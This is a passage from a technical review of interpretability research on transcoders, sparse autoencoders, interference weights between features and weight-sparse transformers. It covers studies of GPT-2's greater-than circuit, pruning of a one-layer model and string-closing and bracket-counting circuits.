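The hidden text therefore seemed to contain an opening parenthesis, a surname, a year and a semicolon, in that order. Tracing a second prompt again gave a parenthesis and a year, along with a feature whose top de-embedding tokens included "Accessed", "Neuroscience" and "Springer". The researchers guessed that feature 355 responds to semicolons in academic citations. When they looked at the text, the feature's top examples included "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)", the passage they had traced first, and they found no unrelated examples.

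In this study, the researchers interpreted features almost entirely from static weights, but they used activations to decide which of the thousands of features to look at. The rules also let them come close to reading the prompt, because layer-0 features mostly represent single tokens, and a list of the active ones with their de-embeddings nearly reveals the text. In seven of the nine studies, they therefore also banned looking at the activations of layer-0 features.

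They graded five of their nine guesses as successes, two as mostly successful and two as failures. One success was the guess that a feature is largely uninterpretable and sometimes responds to Cyrillic text. In one failure, they traced a feature to words such as "estimated" and "total" and guessed that it responds to phrases like "with a total estimated". It turned out to respond to a broader kind of local context, and many of its weaker activations looked quite different. In the other, they guessed biology for a feature that also responds to chemistry, psychology and economics. Nine self-graded guesses about features from one layer are too few to estimate a success rate. But guessing what a feature does before reading its examples is still a harder test than explaining it afterward.

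### The greater-than task

The prompt "The war lasted from 1737 to 17" should continue with a number above 37. Michael Hanna and colleagues had found that the layer-10 MLP of GPT-2 small is important for this task, and had analysed it neuron by neuron. Dunefsky and colleagues repeated the analysis with transcoders on 100 prompts of this form, one for each two-digit ending of the first year.

They first traced a single prompt and found that the strongest paths ran from layer-10 features back through head 1 of layer 9, as in the earlier work. They then picked the layer-10 features whose activations varied most over the 100 prompts, and looked up the static weights connecting layer-0 features to them through that head. The layer-0 features with the largest weights had two-digit numbers among their top de-embedding tokens. They had not expected such a clear result, because only 100 of the more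 than 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary are two-digit numbers.

On the output side, they computed how much each layer-10 feature directly raises or lowers the score of each two-digit number. The three features whose effects varied most are each active for a certain range of starting years, raising the scores of later years and lowering those of earlier ones. A few such features, covering different ranges, would be a simple way to compute "greater than".

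To compare features with neurons, Dunefsky and colleagues kept only the $k$ features or neurons that varied most and set the others in that layer to zero. They measured the probability that the model gives to later years minus the probability it gives to the rest, averaged over the 100 prompts. With fewer than 24 units, the transcoder features did better than the same number of neurons. Adding the 24th feature, number 5315, made performance drop sharply, possibly because this feature raises the scores of all two-digit numbers about equally. They also report the results without it.

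A handful of transcoder features recovers most of the model's performance, though the transcoder never recovers all of it. It takes many more neurons to reach the same level. I have less confidence in the curve with feature 5315 removed, because the researchers chose to remove that feature after seeing the harm it caused.

 

The ranking by variance also depends on the scale of each feature, which is partly arbitrary, so a different scaling could have changed feature 5315's rank.

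### Comparison with SAEs

Transcoders would be a poor replacement for SAEs if their features were harder to understand. To compare the two, Dunefsky and colleagues shuffled together 50 random features from a transcoder and 50 from an SAE, both for layer 15 of Pythia-410M. They then judged whether the text that most activated each feature showed a pattern, without knowing whether the feature came from the transcoder or the SAE.

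| | Transcoder | SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretable | 41 | 38 |
| Possibly interpretable | 8 | 8 |
| Not interpretable | 1 | 4 |

The two models were well matched, with 44 and 48 features active per token and almost the same effect on the language model's loss. A gap of three features in 50 could easily be due to chance, and the researchers conclude only that SAE and transcoder features are about equally interpretable. Among the interpretable features, 16 from the SAE but only 6 from the transcoder seemed to respond to a single token regardless of context.

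They also compared how much the language model's loss rises when the output of a transcoder or an SAE replaces the MLP's output. Transcoders did at least as well as SAEs at each level of sparsity on all three models. However, the learning rate was tuned on transcoders and reused for the SAEs, which may have disadvantaged the SAEs.

Later results are mixed on this point. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, had a language model describe each feature, then tested whether the description could be used to pick out text on which the feature is active. On Pythia-160M with 32 active features, transcoders scored 78.7% and SAEs 70.2%. But the transcoder raised the model's loss by 1.23%, compared with 1.10% for the SAE. With 64 active features, the increases were 1.46% and 0.79%.

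Paulo and colleagues then added a "skip connection", a learned matrix that maps the MLP's input directly to its output alongside the features. This brought the increases down to 0.73% and 0.59% without lowering the interpretability scores. The skip matrix is the same for every input, so the weights between features stay static. However, each weight needs extra terms for the skip matrices in the layers between the two features, and a large matrix is not easy to interpret.

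### What the fixed weight leaves out

The virtual weight between two transcoder features is the same for every input, but whether the connection matters also depends on attention, thresholds and how well the transcoder matches the MLP.

For a path through an attention head, only the factor $e_i \cdot W_{OV}\,d_j$ is fixed. In the study of feature 355, the year before the semicolon contributed through head 6 of layer 5 on the first prompt and through head 9 of layer 2 on the second. The static weights through each head were available, but the researchers needed the attention shares to identify which head the year contributed through on each prompt. In the greater-than task, they also relied on one head that matters on those particular prompts.

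A large weight raises the target's pre-activation, but the target becomes active only if its pre-activation exceeds a threshold. In another blind study, Dunefsky and colleagues followed static weights from feature 235 to layer-0 features for "captured" as well as "caught". They guessed that feature 235 responds to past-tense synonyms of "to catch", but its top examples contained only forms of "caught".

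*Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain et al., 2025) therefore checks interpretations based on the weights against the running model. Its method, WeightLens, automates reading de-embeddings and static weights. It collects the tokens whose weights to a feature stand out from the rest, then runs the model and keeps only those that activate the feature. Many features depend on context, so no list of tokens could describe them.

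The approximation error is the most serious of these limits, because the weight belongs to the transcoder and not to the original model. Dunefsky and colleagues found that feature 355 had an activation of about 12.5 on a short citation in the original model, but only about 4.9 when transcoders replaced all the earlier MLPs. In the original model, feature 235 had an activation of 19.97 on "He was caught" and 0.81 on "He caught the ball". With the transcoders, the two values were 16.45 and 9.00. The replacement loses much of the original model's distinction between the two uses of "caught", so no analysis of the transcoders' weights could fully explain that distinction.

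### How closely transcoders follow the MLP

A transcoder could also produce the right output by a different mechanism from the original network's. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025), an informal note that Olah describes as very preliminary, gives a simple example. The original network computes the absolute value of each input coordinate separately, using two ReLU neurons per coordinate. A transcoder trained on random inputs learns the same solution. When Olah makes 5% of the training data a single repeated input, with the first three coordinates equal to 1 and the others 0, the transcoder learns an extra feature that activates on this input and produces all three outputs at once.

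The original network has no such feature. The transcoder learns it because the sparsity penalty is lower for one active feature than for three. The feature's static weights would make the three coordinates appear to affect one another, although they are independent in the original network. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports a related problem for cross-layer transcoders, which can replace a multi-step circuit with a sum of one-step circuits.

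As a remedy, Olah proposes penalising the difference between the transcoder's Jacobian and the MLP's during training. In the toy problem this removed the false feature but left some of the others slightly rotated. He doubts that a perfect match is desirable in real models, because superposition probably adds small entries to the MLP's Jacobian that do not reflect real mechanisms.

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, tested transcoders against a known answer in a language model. They trained a small model on children's stories. Each of its MLPs has 8,192 neurons and keeps only the 8 most active at each token. They then trained a transcoder and an SAE on one layer, each with the same number of features and the same sparsity as the MLP. The transcoder's error was 0.01 on a normalised scale, against 0.038 for the SAE.

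For each true neuron, they also found the learned feature whose output direction was closest to the neuron's own. The average cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the SAE. The transcoder was clearly better, but it recovered the directions only partly, even though its error was about 1% and it could have copied the layer almost exactly.

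In ordinary language models the match looks weaker. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) measured the cosine similarity between the Jacobians of transcoders and MLPs, treating each matrix as one long vector. For layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, it was about 0.3. What they call neuron features, whose encoder and decoder vectors both closely match those of a single MLP neuron, reached 0.3 on their own, while all the other features together reached only about 0.05.

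They also trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting weights. With about 32,000 features, some 9,800 had a close match in the other run, but with a million features, only about 22,000 did, and nearly half of those were neuron features. So although the weight between two features is the same for every input, a second training run may not produce those features or the weight between them.

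Shabalin and Piotrowski next kept only the most active neurons for each token and trained one linear map to correct their output. This replacement reproduced the MLP's output less accurately than a transcoder did, but it kept the model's predictions closer to the original. Some of what transcoders reconstruct therefore seems to matter little for the model's behaviour. However, transcoders were much better at representing specific two-word phrases. The best transcoder feature responded to the target phrase in 75.6% of cases, and the best neuron in almost none. They compared mechanisms using only derivatives, so interventions might give different results.

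In narrow settings, a model can behave much as it did before its MLPs were replaced with transcoders. *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) replaced all 12 MLPs of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. On a set of icon images, the model's top answer stayed the same in 90.2% of cases, and its accuracy fell from 74.3% to 72.9%.

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) replaced all four MLPs of a small language model at once. At the same sparsity, transcoders raised the loss more than the group's own method, which splits the model's weight matrices into many simple parts. The comparison favoured the group's method because they trained it on the model's final output but trained the transcoders on one layer's output at a time. When they trained both for the same objective, their method no longer had a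 consistent advantage, although the transcoders then tended to do well only under the conditions used in training.

Bushnaq and colleagues also have an objection that does not depend on these scores. A transcoder computes its output with a different kind of function from the network's own layers, so its weights are hard to relate to the model's parameters. A researcher who finds a harmful connection between two transcoder features, for example, would still not know which of the model's own weights to change.

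## Interference weights: why fixed weights between features are hard to read

Even a transcoder that matched its MLP perfectly would have interference weights, which are accidental connections between features that share a narrow residual stream.

### Why unrelated features end up connected

Suppose 1,000 features write to a 100-dimensional stream, and each should affect only its counterpart in a later layer. The matrix of intended weights then has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so its rank, the number of linearly independent rows, is 1,000. The actual weights are dot products of decoder and encoder vectors with only 100 entries each, so their matrix has rank at most 100, and no choice of vectors can make it equal the intended one.

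Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the theory, give the size of the mismatch. If each of $d$ features writes to and reads from $m$ dimensions with the same vector of length 1, then the weights between different features satisfy

$$\sum_{i \neq j} V_{ij}^2 \;\geq\; \frac{d\,(d-m)}{m} .$$

The diagonal of the table adds up to $d$, and at most $m$ of the table's eigenvalues can be non-zero, so the squares of all the entries add up to at least $d^2/m$. The diagonal contributes $d$ to that sum, so the squares of the off-diagonal entries add up to at least $d^2/m - d$. In the example, this is 9,000 spread over 999,000 pairs. The root-mean-square weight between unrelated features is therefore at least about 0.095, compared with an intended weight of 1.

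Using different vectors for reading and writing can lower the total squared error to $d-m$, or 900. But when the features are spread evenly, the best reading vectors do this by shrinking every weight to a tenth of its size, so the unintended weights stay just as large relative to the intended ones.

The bound applies to the total, so some pairs can have a weight of exactly zero. It also assumes the later layer needs all 1,000 features separately. If they all fed a single target, the intended table would have rank 1 and the stream could carry it without error.

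A nonlinearity can suppress the effects of unintended weights without removing the weights. Shi and colleagues give the example of three features in a plane, 120 degrees apart, so that each pair has an overlap of −0.5. If only one feature is active, the other two receive negative input, a ReLU sets them to zero, and the network recovers all three values exactly. If all three are equally active, their vectors cancel and the network gives the same output as it would with no active features. Unintended weights half as large as the intended ones therefore cause no error as long as only one feature is active at a time, so there is little pressure during training to remove them.

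### A toy model with known wiring

Olah and colleagues studied this in their 2025 note by reinterpreting the toy network from 2022, which compresses features into a few numbers and then recovers them. Its output is

$$x' = \text{ReLU}(W^{\top}W x + b) ,$$

so we can also see it as a circuit that should connect each input feature to its own output and to nothing else. The table of virtual weights is $U = W^{\top}W$. They used 100 features, 20 dimensions and inputs in which each feature is active 2% of the time. They stopped training early because the result then looked more like a real language model.

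In two training runs from different random seeds, the intended weights came out clearly positive, while the unintended weights in one run had no relation to those in the other. After full training, the intended weights agreed perfectly between runs, but the unintended ones still did not. Bricken and colleagues had found a similar pattern in the weights from features to output tokens in two language models, which suggests that real models have interference weights too.

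But in this toy network a researcher could find the intended weights simply by looking for large ones. In the language model, the feature for base64 text had useful and accidental weights of overlapping sizes. Olah and colleagues therefore built a second toy network to approximate

$$y = \text{ReLU}(Ax + v) ,$$

where $A$ connects 128 input features to 128 outputs. $A$ has 8 blocks of 16 features, a tenth of the weights within each block are non-zero, and there are none between blocks. The network has to pass everything through 16 dimensions, and each input feature is active 30% of the time. In this setting, the real and accidental weights overlap in size. The researchers had to search for a setting with this property and others that they wanted, and the combination did not survive training to convergence. The experiment shows that the problem can arise but not how common it is.

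The note offers two definitions of interference, which can disagree. The first is the difference between the actual weights and the ideal weights the model would have if the narrow stream did not force them into superposition. The second removes a single weight $U_{ij}$ and measures the change in loss, $\Delta L(U_{ij})$. If the loss rises, the weight is real, and if it falls or stays the same, the weight is interference. Suppose the ideal weight is 1 and the compressed network has 0.7. The first definition gives −0.3 of interference at that connection, while the second counts the whole 0.7 as real if removing it raises the loss.

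Both definitions require a computation for every pair of features, and ten million features make 100 trillion pairs. Olah and colleagues therefore tested substitutes that take less computation, including the size of the weight, how often the two features are active together, and averages of attributions over many inputs. They counted a weight as real if removing it raised the loss by more than 0.0001. The substitutes looked much more promising when they counted each weight in proportion to its effect on the loss instead of counting all real weights equally.

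Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Matryoshka attribution*, but froze the matrix that compresses the inputs. They argue that removing one weight at a time ignores how weights act together, so they kept the $k$ highest-ranked of the 16,384 virtual weights, set the others to zero, and measured the loss for different values of $k$. Their method learns the ranking by gradient descent and draws a new $k$ at each training step, so the ranking has to work however many weights remain. It did better than all the substitutes from the note, and the network reached a lower loss with some weights removed than with every weight in place.

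Correlations between features make large weights even harder to interpret. Olah and colleagues trained another toy network on two groups of 100 features that are never active on the same input. The weights between the groups varied more than those within each group, and some were very large and negative. Shi and colleagues explain that features that rarely occur together can point in opposite directions without hurting the network's performance much. So a large negative weight may mean that one feature suppresses the other, or only that the two are never active together.

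Recovering the ideal weights mathematically, as engineers recover a sparse signal from a few measurements, would require the compressed weights to be a sum of contributions from the ideal ones. Olah and colleagues doubt that they are. In their example, two features share one dimension by pointing in opposite directions. If the circuit has to double both, a single weight of 2 is enough, but adding up the two ideal weights would give 4.

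Interference weights still affect what a model does, and one hypothesis is that they help cause adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model fail. Olah and colleagues think alignment researchers can probably ignore these weights, but say they are not fully convinced.

### A one-layer transformer written out in full

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (2026), Nicholas Turner, Jeffrey Wu and Joshua Batson looked for interference in a trained transformer. They define an interference weight as a virtual weight whose effect on the model's behaviour is irrelevant or harmful.

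Their transformer has one layer, a 256-dimensional residual stream, four attention heads, 1,024 MLP neurons and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. They trained it on about 98 million tokens of English text and code. It has no normalisation, so every path is a fixed product of matrices. They replaced the MLP with a transcoder of 4,096 features and multiplied out all the paths between tokens, features and output scores (logits), which gave six families of virtual weights. The input side has 5,120 units, one for each token and one for each of the 1,024 positions.

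| Family | What a weight connects | Number of weights |
|---|---|---|
| QK | A token or position with one that a head might read from | 104,857,600 |
| Tokens→Features | An input at the current position to a transcoder feature | 20,971,520 |
| Tokens→OV→Features | An input that a head has moved, to a transcoder feature | 83,886,080 |
| Tokens→Logits | An input at the current position to an output score | 20,971,520 |
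| Tokens→OV→Logits | An input that a head has moved, to an output score | 83,886,080 |
| Features→Logits | A transcoder feature to an output score | 16,777,216 |

The families that involve attention have separate weights for each of the four heads. The QK weights determine the attention shares, so nothing has to be frozen from a stored run. Together, the six families have 331,350,016 weights, while the original transformer has about 2.9 million parameters. The expanded model has more than a hundred times as many because every pair of units has its own weight, whereas in the original model all pairs share the stream's 256 dimensions. With a per-token correction for the transcoder's error, the expanded model gives exactly the same output as the original.

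### Effectiveness and helpfulness

To find out which of these weights matter, Turner, Wu and Batson measure two properties. Effectiveness is how much a weight changes the model's predictions, whether for better or worse. Let $a$ be the vector of a weight's attributions to the logits on one token, and $p$ the model's probabilities for the next token. Then

$$\text{fisher}(w) = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\text{Var}_p(a)\right] = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_x\!\left[a^{\top}F a\right], \qquad F = \text{diag}(p) - pp^{\top} .$$

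This estimates the KL divergence (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ) between the predictions with and without the weight. It is measured in nats, like the loss. $F$ is the Fisher information matrix, and the expectation is an average over about 537 million tokens.

If the weight leads to only one logit $j$, the formula becomes

$$\text{fisher}(w) = \tfrac12\,w^2\,\mathbb{E}_x\!\left[s^2\,p_j(1-p_j)\right],$$

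where $s$ is the source's activation. Take a weight of 2 whose source has activation 1 on one token in a thousand. If the target token has a probability of 0.1 at those places, the effectiveness is ½ × 4 × 0.001 × 0.09, or 0.00018. If its probability is one in a million, the effectiveness is about 90,000 times smaller, although the weight is the same.

For a weight that leads to a feature, Turner, Wu and Batson recompute the feature's activation without that weight and apply the feature's threshold to the result. This detects a source that keeps the feature off, which an ordinary attribution would miss.

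Helpfulness is the average change in the loss when one weight is removed, which is the $\Delta L$ of the toy model. It is positive if the loss rises. For a weight that leads to logit $j$, it is

$$\mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\log\!\left(1 - p_j(1-e^{-sw})\right) + s\,w\,\mathbf{1}_{j=t}\right],$$

where $t$ is the token that actually comes next and $\mathbf{1}_{j=t}$ is 1 if that token is $j$ and 0 otherwise. With $w = 2$, $s = 1$ and $p_j = 0.1$, removing the weight lowers the loss by about 0.09 whenever some other token comes next, and raises it by about 1.91 whenever $j$ does. The weight is therefore helpful only if $j$ comes next in more than about 4.5% of these cases.

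A single weight usually helps on some tokens and hurts on others, so finding out whether it helps on average takes a lot of data. For weights that lead to features or set attention, it also takes a lot of computation. The researchers therefore measured helpfulness on samples of weights, mostly over a billion tokens.

### When the largest weights mislead

The model can complete the word "ACETYLCHOLINE" by predicting "E" after "IN". None of the three paths that contribute to this prediction gives "E" its highest score. The top token is " Mrs" for the direct path from the current token, "ely" for the attention path, and "ATION" for the MLP path. "E" has the highest combined score because all three paths score it fairly high.

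The largest direct weight from "IN" leads to "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training text, so any effect this weight has on the output makes the prediction worse. The weight is about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN", because other paths already make "utions" very unlikely. Ranking the weights from "IN" by effectiveness moves "utions" far down the list and puts "T" and "E" in the first two places. The source and target are both ordinary tokens, so a poor transcoder cannot be the reason for the strange weight.

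For some features, the largest weights are the useful ones. One feature responds to Chinese text, and its largest weights lead to the East Asian full stop and to bytes that begin Chinese characters. Its most negative weights lead to pieces of European words, such as " European" and " fran". Ranking its weights by effectiveness or helpfulness barely changes the list.

Ranking weights by effectiveness improves the order in most of the examples, but it does not always separate helpful weights from harmful ones. For example, one feature responds to the ends of words in European languages, especially French, yet its largest weights connect it to Arabic tokens. Ranking by effectiveness moves these weights down, but some harmful weights stay mixed in with the helpful ones.

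In a feature that responds to line breaks in computer code, the largest positive weights are misleading for a different reason. The model does use these weights, which come from positions in the text, but position also affects the feature through attention, and the two effects almost cancel. Together they never exceed about 30% of what the feature needs to become active. The line-break token has only a weak positive weight. The strongest negative weights come from other kinds of white space and prevent the feature from activating there. Attention to earlier code tokens such as "public" activates the feature.

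Turner, Wu and Batson sampled 1,111 weights from across the whole model, covering the full range of effectiveness. The least effective weights had almost no influence on the loss, and those in the middle range were a mix of helpful and harmful. The most effective weights were all helpful, and in each family the most helpful of these reduced the loss at least ten times as much as any harmful weight increased it. Ranking the weights by size gave no such consistent gap.

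### How many weights are left after pruning

If most virtual weights were interference, removing them should leave a sparse, readable model. Turner, Wu and Batson removed weights starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on text they had not used for the ranking. The original model's loss is 3.38, compared with 8.32 for random guessing. From a random sample of 7,765 weights, they also estimated how many weights it would take to preserve most of the total helpfulness, summed over all weights that help.

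| Share of weights kept | Approximate number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 182 million | Loss rises by 0.0001 |
| 30% | 99 million | Loss rises by 0.01 |
| 15% | 50 million | Loss rises by 0.07 |
| 13.6% | 45 million | Estimated to keep 99% of total helpfulness |
| 2.43% | 8 million | Estimated to keep 90% of total helpfulness |

Removing 70% of the weights barely affects performance, and removing 85% increases the loss by less than 0.1 nats. This works much better than removing the smallest weights first. But keeping only 1% of the weights, about as many as the original model has parameters, hurts performance badly.

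In the random sample, 47.6% of the weights had positive average helpfulness, which would mean about 158 million helpful weights in the whole model. Another 12.7% had no effect. If we count only weights whose effect is statistically distinguishable from zero, tens of percent are still helpful.

The 47.6% figure probably makes the model look denser than it is. Nearly 40% of the sampled weights were harmful on average, so the two groups are close in number, and most of the effects are tiny. But the helpful weights' combined effect is about 13 times that of the harmful ones. Some weights may also help by accident. Olah and colleagues point out that features are often not perfectly monosemantic, so keeping interference weights can slightly lower the loss.

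The 2.43% figure may also be too high. About 190 of the sampled weights account for 90% of the total helpfulness, and the sample covers only about one weight in 43,000. If a few extremely helpful weights exist, the sample probably missed most of them, and a smaller share might be enough. However, keeping even 90% of the total helpfulness would take more than 8 million weights, in a model with 2.9 million parameters.

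### Wrong units or a dense computation?

Turner, Wu and Batson conclude that removing interference will not produce a sparse model as long as the units are tokens and these features. They think this reflects the choice of units more than the model itself. For instance, a single unit for "a word has just ended" could replace the direct links from every word-ending token to every word-starting token, much as counting a shared stream channel as a unit shortens a circuit.

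All 331 million weights come from 2.9 million parameters, so a compact description of them exists. It remains uncertain whether there is a compact description that people can read.

There is some evidence that better features would make these weights easier to read. In *Sparsely-connected Cross-layer Transcoders*, Drori (2025) trained transcoders and SAEs on the six-layer model Pythia-70M together with masks that switch off most virtual weights between features. One feature, which responds to capitalised words after "of", still had connections from 169 earlier features. Most of these seemed to respond to "of" in different contexts, so a single feature for "of" might have replaced nearly all of them. Shabalin and Piotrowski found some transcoder features that apparently respond only to the word "red" and take the place of several active neurons. These features' weights are close to combinations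 of the neurons' weights. Shabalin and Piotrowski call this weak evidence, and it comes from one prompt.

But a better set of features may be hard to find. Drori cites an argument by Lucius Bushnaq that a model may need both a broad direction, such as "animal", and narrow ones, such as "elephant". A dictionary with both would count the shared part twice when it reconstructs the activations. Drori's own results are inconclusive. The error fell as he allowed more connections, but it stayed high even without masking, and many features never became active. He expects clear gains in readability only for features with fewer than about 20 connections.

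Part of the computation may also be dense in any readable set of units. A token such as "IN" makes most of the 4,096 possible next tokens either more or less likely than usual, so even an ideal table linking tokens directly to next tokens would have few exact zeros. Grouping tokens into classes could shorten the table, but pairs such as "New" and "York" would still need their own entries.

Bushnaq and colleagues split a model's weights into parts, some of which are used on almost every token. For example, two parts that together direct attention to the previous token matter on 96.7% and 99.8% of tokens. This density across inputs is different from having many connections, but it shows that some parts of a computation are still used often even with different units. Turner, Wu and Batson say that virtual weights between such parts would also contain interference.

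*Compressed Computation* (2025) studies a toy network that has to compute the logical AND of pairs of inputs. Each output depends on only two inputs, but the network computes it with a dense combination of neurons. Much the same pattern appears even when the first layer is frozen at random values. Whether the network counts as sparse therefore depends on whether we are describing the function it computes or how it computes it.

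A third possible explanation for the pruning results is that ranking weights one at a time is a poor way to choose which to keep. Turner, Wu and Batson suspect that no ranking of this kind would do much better than theirs, but they also expect weights to interact when many are removed together. In the line-break feature, for example, removing one position weight disturbs a cancellation and may look harmful, while removing all the position weights might do little harm. Arora and colleagues' learned rankings account for such interactions and did better in the toy model, but no one has reported trying them on the 331 million weights of the one-layer model.

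The units are therefore a plausible but unproven cause of the problem. The most direct evidence would be a new set of units that let researchers discard nearly all the weights with little loss in performance, but Turner, Wu and Batson do not yet have one.

### What one layer can and cannot show

The study found interference between tokens, features and logits in a one-layer model, which has no virtual weights between transcoder features in different layers. Those are the weights researchers most want to read in larger models, and the same geometry applies to them. Researchers had earlier found that many virtual weights in Claude 3.5 Haiku go unused over millions of tokens because their source and target are never active together, but they did not measure whether removing these weights changes the loss.

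The amount of interference may also differ in larger models. By Shi and colleagues' bound, 4,096 features in 256 dimensions must have a typical overlap of at least 0.06. For ten million features in 10,000 dimensions, the minimum is only 0.01, but each feature has ten million others that could interfere with it.

The study depends on a single transcoder, and the researchers say that several of its features are polysemantic. They also left the transcoder's error out of the scoring, so the scores don't cover that part of the MLP. The example of "IN" and "utions" avoids this problem, but the density figures for weights to and from features do not. The transformer was still improving when training ended, so a fully trained one might have less interference.

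Helpfulness, like any ablation result, holds only for the text researchers measure it on, here English and code. Researchers also cannot remove one harmful virtual weight from the original model without changing many others, because all virtual weights are products of the same few matrices.

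## Training with few non-zero weights

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers in which nearly all the weights are exactly zero, rather than removing interference weights from a finished model. A researcher can rule out most direct connections in these transformers without running them.

### Keeping only the largest weights

The models resemble GPT-2 and learn to predict Python code. Most have 8 layers and a 2,048-dimensional residual stream. At each training step, a standard optimiser adjusts all the weights. The training procedure then sets all but the largest entries in each matrix, by absolute value, to zero. The optimiser still computes updates for the weights at zero, so a connection can return if its update is large enough.

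Training starts with every weight in use, and the researchers steadily lower the share of non-zero weights over the first half of training, to about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models. The limit applies to token embeddings and biases as well as the weights inside the layers. A mild limit on the number of active units also helped, but a much stricter one made the models worse at the same circuit size.

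One part of the model stays dense: a table that adjusts the score of each possible next token based only on the current token. Without it, the few non-zero weights would have to store which tokens usually follow which. The table has many entries, but each one is easy to understand.

In a model of fixed size, reducing the number of non-zero weights makes circuits smaller and predictions worse. Widening the model while keeping that number constant makes circuits smaller and predictions better, and leaves each unit with fewer connections. The researchers say it remains a challenge to go beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the models interpretable.

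### Finding the circuit for a task

The researchers wrote 20 tasks in which the model has to choose between two possible next tokens. In one, it closes a string with a single or a double quotation mark. In another, it continues with `.add` or `+=`, depending on whether a variable was defined earlier as a set or a string. In others, the correct token depends on whether a loop is a `for` or a `while` loop, or on how many brackets are open.

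For each task, the method searches for a circuit, the smallest set of nodes that can still do the task. A node is a neuron, an attention channel (one entry of a query, key or value vector), or a point where a layer reads from or writes to one channel of the residual stream. Each node has a trainable number and stays in the circuit if that number is positive. Otherwise, the method holds the node's value at its average.

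Gradient descent adjusts these numbers to reduce the task error plus a penalty for each node kept. Keeping a node is a yes-or-no choice with no useful slope, so the method uses the slope of a smooth curve instead. The method keeps the same nodes for all prompts and positions. The researchers then pick the number of nodes that gives a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right token.

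Averaged over the tasks, circuits in a sparse model had about one sixteenth as many edges as circuits in a dense model with a similar loss on ordinary code. Part of this difference comes from how edges are counted. The method removes whole nodes and counts every non-zero weight between the remaining ones, so 10 nodes that feed 10 others have 100 edges in a dense model even if only a few of those edges matter. Removing a circuit's nodes while leaving the rest of the model intact severely damaged performance on the task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

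### The circuit that closes a string

The string-closing circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. In code such as `print("hello`, the opening bracket and quotation mark form a single token, either `("` or `('`, and the model has to choose between `")` and `')` to close the string.

1. In the first MLP, two neurons respond to the opening token. One is positive for both kinds of quotation mark, so it detects that a string has started. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
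2. Each neuron writes to its own channel of the residual stream at that position, and the two values stay there until layer 10.
3. A head in layer 10 reads the detector's channel with its key and the other channel with its value. Its query at the last position is roughly constant, so the head attends mainly to the position where the detector was active.
4. The head copies the value from there to the last position. A positive value raises the score of `")`, and a negative value raises the score of `')`.

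For example, if the opening token gets 0.9 of the attention and its value is 2 for a double mark and −2 for a single one, the head writes 1.8 or −1.8. The mechanism needs 12 nodes because reading from a channel and writing to it count as separate nodes. A single neuron that reads one channel and writes to another counts as 3 nodes and 2 edges.

The researchers also tested the claim about the query on all kinds of training text. Fixing the query at a constant raised the loss by 0.000026 nats per token, compared with 0.000147 for setting it to zero. The query is therefore close to constant in general, not only on the prompts for this task.

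### Could a researcher find these circuits without the task?

The weights in this circuit are static, but Gao and colleagues used task data to find it. They pruned the model using prompts written for the task, and they worked out what the nodes represent mainly from their activations. To judge whether someone could find such circuits from the weights alone, they chose three that looked simple and counted the edges connecting the circuits' main components to the rest of the model.

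| Circuit | Components | Edges to the rest of the model | Edges per component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing a string | 2 neurons, 2 attention channels | 41 | about 10 |
| Tracking a variable's type | 7 attention channels | 100 | about 14 |
| Counting brackets, main part | 6 channels | 283 | about 47 |
| Counting brackets, parts left out of the description | 11 attention channels, 48 neurons | 1,217 | about 21 |

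The string-closing circuit uses 9 of its 41 edges. The other 32 presumably serve other purposes, and some of the circuit's nodes respond to more than one thing on ordinary code. A researcher who came across one of the circuit's neurons by chance would have only about ten connections to check. Gao and colleagues are optimistic that this would be enough to work out the circuit, but they do not report trying it.

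They think the other two circuits would be harder to find this way. The variable-type circuit has only slightly more edges per component, but it works in two steps, so with 14 edges per component there are about 200 possible paths of length two from any starting point.

Bracket counting is an example of what task data adds. The embedding of an opening bracket writes to three residual stream channels, and a head in layer 2 adds these up into a signal active at each opening bracket. This head's query is almost zero, so it attends equally to all earlier positions and writes the average of the signal. A head in layer 4 compares this average with a threshold, and if the average is above it, the model closes the list with two brackets instead of one.

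This mechanism should fail on long nested lists, because the average falls as the text gets longer. Two opening brackets give an average of 0.2 in a 10-token text but only 0.05 in a 40-token text, which is lower than the 0.1 from one bracket in 10 tokens. The complete model did fail on long nested lists, as did dense models of similar ability. Placing unmatched opening brackets in a comment before a flat list also made the model close the list with two brackets.

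These predictions are good evidence that the circuit describes the full model, because they concern inputs the researchers had not used to find it. But a short description of the circuit, with 7 nodes and 4 edges, omits a lot. The researchers removed some redundant components by hand and rescaled two nodes to compensate. Someone reading only the weights would face all 1,500 edges without knowing which components are redundant.

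### Small circuits that misdescribe the model

A pruned circuit might also do a task differently from the full model. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) looked for this problem in two-layer transformers trained on simple stories. Drori trained a dense model and three sparse ones, in which 1 in 64, 1 in 200 and 1 in 500 weights were non-zero.

Drori compared three sparse models with a dense one on three tasks. In "when leo ran to the beach, he", the model matches a pronoun to a name. In "when rita was at the house, alex hugged her", it has to match the pronoun to the first of two names. In the third task, it chooses between a full stop and a question mark. The sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one on both pronoun tasks. On the third task, only two of the three sparse models did, and by a smaller margin. Drori counted nodes, so this advantage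 does not depend on how one counts edges.

He then found four signs that the circuits were unfaithful:

- **A nonsense task.** He changed the first task so that the correct next word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. Pruning still found a circuit that was more than 95% accurate, with about 30 nodes. The real task took about 10.
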